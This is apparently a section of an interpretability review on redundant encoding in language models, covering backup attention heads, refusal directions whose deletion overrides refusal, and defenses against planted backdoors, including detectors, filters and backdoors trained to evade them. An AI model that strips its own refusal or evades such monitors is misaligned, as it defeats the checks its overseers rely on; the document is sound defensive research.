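Some attention heads can preserve an answer when others are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined how GPT-2 completes a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. Three heads normally supply the name "Mary". Removing all three reduced the name's lead over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the combined contribution of eight other heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held those eight heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. The eight heads kept about 80% of their added importance when normalization was fixed, so normalization was not the main cause of the increase.

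Ahmad and colleagues tested ten later heads on the same task. Seven followed their straight-line law, and all seven acted as counterweights. The two results are compatible. The answer does depend on the extra contribution, but in most of these heads that contribution seems to grow gradually as the main signal weakens.

Tests that remove one component at a time can miss such backups. Gong and colleagues therefore remove the main heads first, then measure how much more each remaining head matters. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. It did much worse in a broader test on four mechanisms, where its average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12.

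Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, with the first one leaving a signal that the job is done. In support, they report that the backup heads start supplying names when given the main heads' usual input.

Removing a head's output leaves the head's input in the residual stream, so another head can read it and do the same computation. But additional heads don't necessarily write in additional directions. All of these heads raise the score of the same name, so a filter on that name's direction, placed after the last of them, should block them all.

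### The geometry of refusal

Refusal is the best-studied example of how ordinary training distributes a behavior. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction that largely controlled refusal in each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused the models to refuse harmless ones.

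In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found a more complicated shape, which they call a concept cone. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions that uses no negative coefficients. They searched for cones in which every direction influences refusal by itself, and found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Larger models seemed to support cones with more dimensions.

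Deleting a single direction in a five-dimensional refusal cone has an effect on refusal. If the other four dimensions were complete backups, deleting one direction would change nothing. The size of the cone therefore measures how many ways there are to disrupt refusal, and a filter may need to remove far fewer directions than that.

Perpendicular directions can also belong to the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting one refusal direction weakened another in later layers, even though the two were perpendicular. They then searched for directions that did not affect one another at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew steadily as they deleted more of these directions together, with smaller gains after the fourth. Deleting several difference-in-means directions from different layers worked no better than deleting one. This suggests that the independent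 directions have partly different effects and that the difference-in-means directions are mostly redundant.

The refusal direction also depends on why the model refuses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them raised the refusal rate in much the same way, but the style of refusal varied. Deleting the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in four categories unrelated to safety. Deleting a single direction estimated from all 11 categories suppressed refusals more broadly.

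This fits the geometry. If 11 directions all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, deleting one removes 0.5², or 25%, of the squared length of each of the others. Deleting their average removes (1 + 10 × 0.5)/11, or 55%, of the squared length of all 11. If the directions were perpendicular, deleting the average would remove only 9%.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself at one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart. The usual difference-in-means direction had a cosine of 0.68 with the first and 0.24 with the second, so it mostly reflects harmful content. When the researchers added it to questions about the model, the model still refused, but its wording shifted toward danger and harm. The exact angles are uncertain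 because each estimate used only ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions.

### Repetition across layers

A July 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tested whether refusal depends on layer 12 of 32, where deletion has the strongest effect. Deleting layer 12's direction at every layer overcame refusal 97% of the time. Deleting each layer's own direction also succeeded 97% of the time, and doing so at every layer except layer 12 succeeded 98% of the time.

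Leaving out layer 12 did not change the rates, but this is limited evidence because whatever layer 12 adds to the residual stream soon reaches the filter at layer 13. The rates were also too close to 100% to reveal a difference, especially since a keyword check had wrongly counted the failures in the first two versions. A finer score of the model's tendency to refuse fell to −3.67 with layer 12's direction everywhere, but only to about −1 in the other two versions.

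The result suggests that the refusal signal recurs at many depths, but it doesn't show that any one layer contains many independent directions. The filters could all have been deleting nearly the same direction after different layers wrote it again.

Suppose a model's state has a topic part and a refusal part. The topic part lies along a different direction for each harmful subject, so a difference-in-means filter mostly misses it. Each of four layers reads the topic part and adds 0.5 to the refusal part, and the model refuses if the refusal part is at least 1 at the end. Without a filter, it reaches 2. A filter after layer 1 removes 0.5, but the next three layers bring it back up to 1.5, so the model still refuses. A single filter after layer 3 would leave 0.5 at the end, and the same filter after every layer would leave 0, so the model wouldn't refuse in either case. Even with only one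 refusal direction, a single filter can therefore fail if enough later layers add to the refusal part again.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives this kind of rewriting as its reason for filtering at all 80 layers of a model. Deleting one direction reduced a behavior that the paper calls derailing from 21 to 9 of 50 answers in one test and from 23 to 5 in another, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. The experiment had no single-layer version, so we can't tell from it how much rewriting took place. The directions from the two tests had a cosine of 0.82, so deleting one would leave about a third of the other's squared length. An inaccurately estimated direction could therefore explain some of the remaining cases.

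To separate repetition across layers from several directions at one layer, a researcher has to vary the number of layers and the number of directions independently, with every filter covering all tokens:

| One direction, one layer | Same direction, every layer | Several directions, one layer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | One direction at that layer is enough |
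| Fails | Works | Fails | Later layers write the direction again, using information that even the wider filter missed |
| Fails | Works | Works | Later layers rebuild the direction from other directions at that layer |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The behavior can use several directions without rebuilding the first |

New probes can help tell these apart. Jiang deleted every direction that the original probe used, and refitted probes still succeeded at the same layer. Such a result suggests that other directions in the layer also carry the information. If a new probe fails right after the filter but succeeds several layers later, the filter probably missed a nonlinear code that later layers converted into a form the probe can read.

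The backdoor experiments cover only parts of this comparison. NEEDLE edited 23 layers at once, so its success doesn't show whether editing one would have been enough. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, corrupting the last trigger token at a single middle layer prevented the switch to French at the next token, so later layers did not rebuild the signal in time. But that test replaced the whole state, while a filter that deletes one direction would leave much more to rebuild from. A fixed trigger may still be easier to filter than refusal because its words are the same every time. A difference-in-means direction is therefore more likely to include the representation of the words themselves as well as the signal that later layers compute from them.

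## What can a filter do when the trigger is unknown?

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can weaken some backdoors and detect others, but no filter tested so far reliably removes an unknown backdoor from a language model. Without triggered prompts, the defender can't compute a difference in means and needs another way to separate the hidden behavior from the rest of what the model does. The defender can add a bottleneck that passes only what clean text requires, train the model to ignore a different trigger, or compare the model with a trusted one. Redundant encoding would weaken some of these defenses much more than others.

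### Filters trained on clean text

In July 2024, Hernandez ran what appears to be the first test of a trained bottleneck filter against backdoors. He planted five backdoors in GPT-2 small by training it on short, simple stories, with poisoned examples making up less than 1% of the data. Each trigger was a single word ("Alpha", "Beta", "Charlie", "Delta" or "Enter"), and the model was trained to follow it with a fixed, slightly nonsensical sentence. The sentence for "Alpha" began "A great silence lies wildly ahead".

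The model learned only Alpha, Beta and Delta well. It exactly reproduced their sentences 94% of the time on average, compared with 6% for Enter and 0.2% for Charlie.

Hernandez then tested 58 configurations, each with one filter at one location. They covered all 12 layers and retained ranks from 100 to 700. Some filters acted on the residual stream, and others on the output of a layer's attention heads or on part of its MLP. He trained each filter on about 30,000 tokens of clean stories, then collected ten completions per trigger.

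By his rough estimate, the filters removed the planted text in about 10% of cases, removed part of it in 60% and left it untouched in 30%. When removal was partial, the model typically began the planted sentence and then drifted into a story, as in "A great silence comes across the meadow". Some removals broke the model, and in one output the word "Sadly" made up more than 90% of the text.

Filters worked slightly better in later layers and on the residual stream, but their rank mattered little: the correlation between rank and result averaged 0.25 in magnitude. At the input to layer 7, filters that kept 100, 300 and 650 dimensions did about equally well against Alpha. By the k/d rule, a filter that kept 650 random dimensions would preserve 85% of the signal's squared length, so the number of deleted dimensions can't explain why the 650-dimension filter worked. More likely, training on clean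 text made the filters discard the trigger signal.

### A contradiction in the results

Hernandez also tried two cruder interventions at the same locations, adding random noise and setting all the activations to zero. He writes that the filters removed more of the planted text than noise did, and that noise removed more than zeroing. His summary table shows the reverse order. These are the averages for the three triggers that worked:

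| Intervention, as labeled in the summary | Exact reproductions | Similarity to the planted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0.985 |
| Trained filter | 52% | 0.725 |
| Random noise | 19% | 0.502 |
| Zeroing | 0.2% | 0.334 |

The similarity score is based on how many character changes it would take to turn the output into the planted sentence. Identical text scores 1, and the two triggers that never worked score about 0.2.

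According to Hernandez's text, filters beat noise by 0.17, noise beat zeroing by 0.22, and zeroing beat no intervention by 0.26. The table shows the same gaps but with filters and zeroing swapped, so Hernandez probably mixed up the two labels in either the text or the table.

His detailed results for Alpha suggest that the error is in the summary table. They include perfect reproductions of the sentence after he zeroed the last layer's attention output, but the table gives a rate of 0.0%. At least one of the table's headings is also wrong, since it lists similarity twice for the filters and omits exact matches. If the labels are swapped, the filters cut exact reproduction from 94% to 0.2%, a much better result than 52%. But this conflicts with his estimate that the filters left the planted text untouched in 30% of cases, so the published figures can't all be right.

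The data support the more modest conclusion that the filters clearly reduced the planted text but did not reliably restore ordinary text, since the average similarity stayed above 0.2 whichever label is correct. Hernandez also left benchmark tests for later work, so we don't know how much the filters harmed the model's other abilities.

Hernandez used this order to explain how the filters work. A filter that only drops dimensions shouldn't remove more than zeroing, which drops all of them, so he suspected that the filters also produce signals that cancel the trigger signal in later layers.

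The detailed Alpha results, which cover only the 13 configurations where the filter did best, give this idea limited support. Zeroing the residual stream removed more than the filter in 10 of 11 cases, as expected, since it erases the whole prompt. At the other two locations, both attention outputs, the filter reduced the similarity to about 0.2, while zeroing left it at about 0.6. Zeroing an attention output removes only what one layer's heads add, so the signal can continue along the residual stream, and a filter that does better must be disturbing later layers. But random noise also lowered the similarity more than zeroing did at both locations, to 0.39 and 0.35, so a general disturbance may be enough, without any precise cancellation.

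The experiment is weak evidence that GPT-2 stored its backdoors redundantly. A single weakened signal could also explain the partial removals that made Hernandez suspect distributed storage. The Alpha sentence has 15 words, so a model with a 90% chance of getting each word right would complete the sentence only 21% of the time. Filters on one layer's attention or MLP output also leave the rest of the residual stream untouched, so a signal can get past them without a second copy.

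### Unlearning one backdoor to weaken another

Bouger and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one trigger can also disable others. They planted eight backdoors in four Llama and Qwen models. Two switched the language, two changed the sentiment, two changed the text to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed phrase, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They also added the six backdoors that didn't switch the language to two Gaperon models, which already had French and German triggers.

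Each backdoor was removed by training the model for 20 steps on text in which 1% of the samples contained the trigger followed by an ordinary continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor barely affected it. Training on similar text without triggers had no effect, so further training alone did not cause the suppression. The result fits the finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that suppressing shared features during training can keep a model from learning new backdoors.

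The fixed phrases were the exception in all six models. They survived almost completely when Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds of backdoor, although removing a fixed phrase weakened some of the others. The researchers suggest that fixed phrases may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, but did not test this.

One proposed defense is to plant a backdoor on purpose and then remove it, in the hope that an unknown one disappears too. In the closest test, on the larger Gaperon model, removing the lowercase backdoor that the researchers had added weakened both the French and German backdoors from pretraining.

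To explain why removing one backdoor sometimes weakens another, the researchers measured how much each attention head and MLP changed during the removal and compared this pattern with the changes from removing the other backdoor directly. The more similar the patterns, the less of the other backdoor remained, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. But the researchers measured the changes on prompts that contained the other backdoor's trigger. Disabling that backdoor would itself change the activations on those prompts, so the similarity may partly result from the suppression rather than cause it.

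Redundancy alone wouldn't defeat this defense, because training can change any number of directions. But a copy of the unknown backdoor could survive if it relies on parts of the network that don't change when the model unlearns the planted one.

The triggers in the main experiments were also very similar. Each consisted of three unusual words, and the models may have learned to ignore that pattern. When the researchers changed the positive-sentiment trigger to ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive-sentiment backdoor, but removing the positive-sentiment backdoor weakened the French one.

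A backdoor that no longer responds to its trigger may still be present in the weights. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the methods it studied for making models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Unlearning a backdoor could have the same weakness.

### Comparing a suspect model with an imitation

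Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for prompts that make a suspect model behave differently from an imitation of it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Start with a public model that the defender trusts, called the reference.
2. Train the reference to reproduce the suspect's residual stream at every layer, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts.
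3. Run both models on a larger set of prompts and measure how far apart their activations are.

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The score for a prompt x is

s(x) = Σ ‖reference state − suspect state‖

where the sum runs over all layers and the states come from the last token of the prompt. A second version of the score uses the angle between the two states instead of the distance.

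One of the test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers computed the angle score for 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. The prompts about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above the average group, even though they mostly lacked the obsessive tone that activates the backdoor. A defender who read the highest-scoring prompts would get a strong hint about the trigger. In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the actual trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

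Spreading the trigger signal over many directions would not hide it from this comparison. Suppose the reference matches the suspect except for the trigger signal, which has length 3 and lies along one direction. The distance between the two states is then 3. If the signal instead has length 1 along each of nine perpendicular directions, the distance is √9, which is also 3. Copies at additional layers would raise the score, because the score sums the distances at all layers. Copies at earlier tokens would change the score only if they affected the state at the last token.

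The harder problem is finding a prompt close enough to the trigger. Many prompts are related to "Harry Potter", but hardly any are related to three random Latin words. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find such arbitrary triggers from ordinary prompts alone. They also tested it only on suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

When the researchers trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the comparison, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to between 9th and 86th. But those backdoors worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, compared with 100% before. This drop in reliability is encouraging for defenders, although the researchers tested only one backdoor.

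The method finds suspicious prompts but doesn't repair the model. If one of those prompts triggers the hidden behavior, the defender can use it to start building a difference-in-means filter.

### Unusual directions in the weights

A defender who has the original version of a fine-tuned model can look for a backdoor without running any prompts. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and applies singular value decomposition to the difference, as *ProjLens* does. It keeps the directions in which the largest components write to the residual stream.

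A monitor then measures the cosine between the model's activations and these directions while the model is in use, and flags the prompt if a cosine falls outside its usual range. In 9 of 13 backdoored models, it always caught the first use of the trigger. Across all 13, the detection rate ranged from 44% to 100%, with false alarms on about 1% of normal prompts.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger could use the same directions as a projection filter. The filter might also remove useful behavior, because the largest components may reflect useful things the model learned during fine-tuning. In commercial models, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions that reflected mathematical problem solving and emoji use, among other things.

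In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translated such directions into lists of words. They planted several kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method, which compares weights, put a word related to the hidden behavior among its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. But they knew which words to look for, and a real auditor would have to recognize them without that knowledge.

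They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger just as high in a control model as in the backdoored one. An unusual direction can therefore show what the fine-tuning data contained without showing that the model has a backdoor.

Redundancy could weaken this kind of analysis, depending on how the copies vary. If a layer writes ten copies of a signal in fixed proportions, they still form a single component of the weight change and a single direction in the activations. Ten independent components are harder to spot. Suppose the total squared size of the backdoor's share of the weight change is 1, and the largest component of the legitimate fine-tuning has a size of 0.5. A backdoor with one component would have a size of 1 and rank first. If it had ten equal components, each would have a size of 0.32 and might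 rank below many harmless ones.

*ProjLens* suppressed two of its four backdoors by removing only the largest component, which is somewhat reassuring. But the same analysis can't be applied to Gaperon's language triggers, because there is no finished model without them to compare against.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found that no method withstood every kind of evasion they tested. Comparing weights failed on different models than comparing activations or outputs did, so a defender has good reason to use both kinds of comparison.

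### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Some defenses work without finding the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by n. Suppose P gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks P for three results:

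1. x + u
2. y − u
3. the sum of those two results

The random number cancels, so the final result is x + y if all three answers are correct. With n = 100, x = 30, y = 45 and u = 62, the first two results are 92 and 83. They add up to 175, and dividing by 100 leaves a remainder of 75, the correct sum.

The probability that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%. The user can repeat the calculation with new values of u and take the most common result, which becomes more reliable with more repetitions. This works even though an attacker may have corrupted P's answer to 30 + 45, because the user queries P on random inputs, where it is usually right, and almost never on that sum directly.

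Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods can remove backdoors when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial function. They also prove it for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The proofs hold however the attacker builds the model, provided it is accurate on average. Redundant encoding therefore gives an attacker no advantage, because the defender uses only the model's answers, not its internal state.

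Language has no known structure of this kind. We can split 30 + 45 into random sums and recombine the answers, but there is no known general way to split a prompt into random prompts whose answers combine into the right reply. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for practical models.

Their definition of success is still a useful standard for filters. A secure method must produce essentially the same result whether or not the original model had a backdoor. Hernandez's filters are meant to do something similar, since they treat every input the same way without looking for a trigger, but they don't guarantee that result.

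### Limits from theory

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a 2022 proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Reviewing earlier work, Petrowitsch and colleagues note that attackers who anticipate a defense based on internal activations can also optimize a model to evade it.

An attacker who can only poison training data is more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies the rule that determines which inputs count as triggers. If a model can learn this rule from labeled examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it too by repeating the attacker's training procedure. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way. The proof assumes that the attacker influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples.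 Known cryptographic backdoors do not satisfy this assumption.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one case, the trigger was a large number at a secret position in the list. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sets of models stayed at chance, about 50%.

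Redundancy inside the network does not affect this argument, because the defender learns the rule from inputs and labels. A defender who recovers the rule can produce as many triggered prompts as a difference-in-means filter requires.

The defender still has to find the first examples. Kaneko also tested a defender who knew the hidden response but not the trigger. This defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and checked which ones produced the response. If the trigger consisted of one or two required strings, the defender needed no more examples than a defender with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts still failed after 10,000 examples, the limit. A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the hidden response faces a harder search.

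In practice, developers use internal monitoring alongside other safeguards. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic considers internal monitoring increasingly urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Monitors that read only a model's text may therefore miss more problems. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
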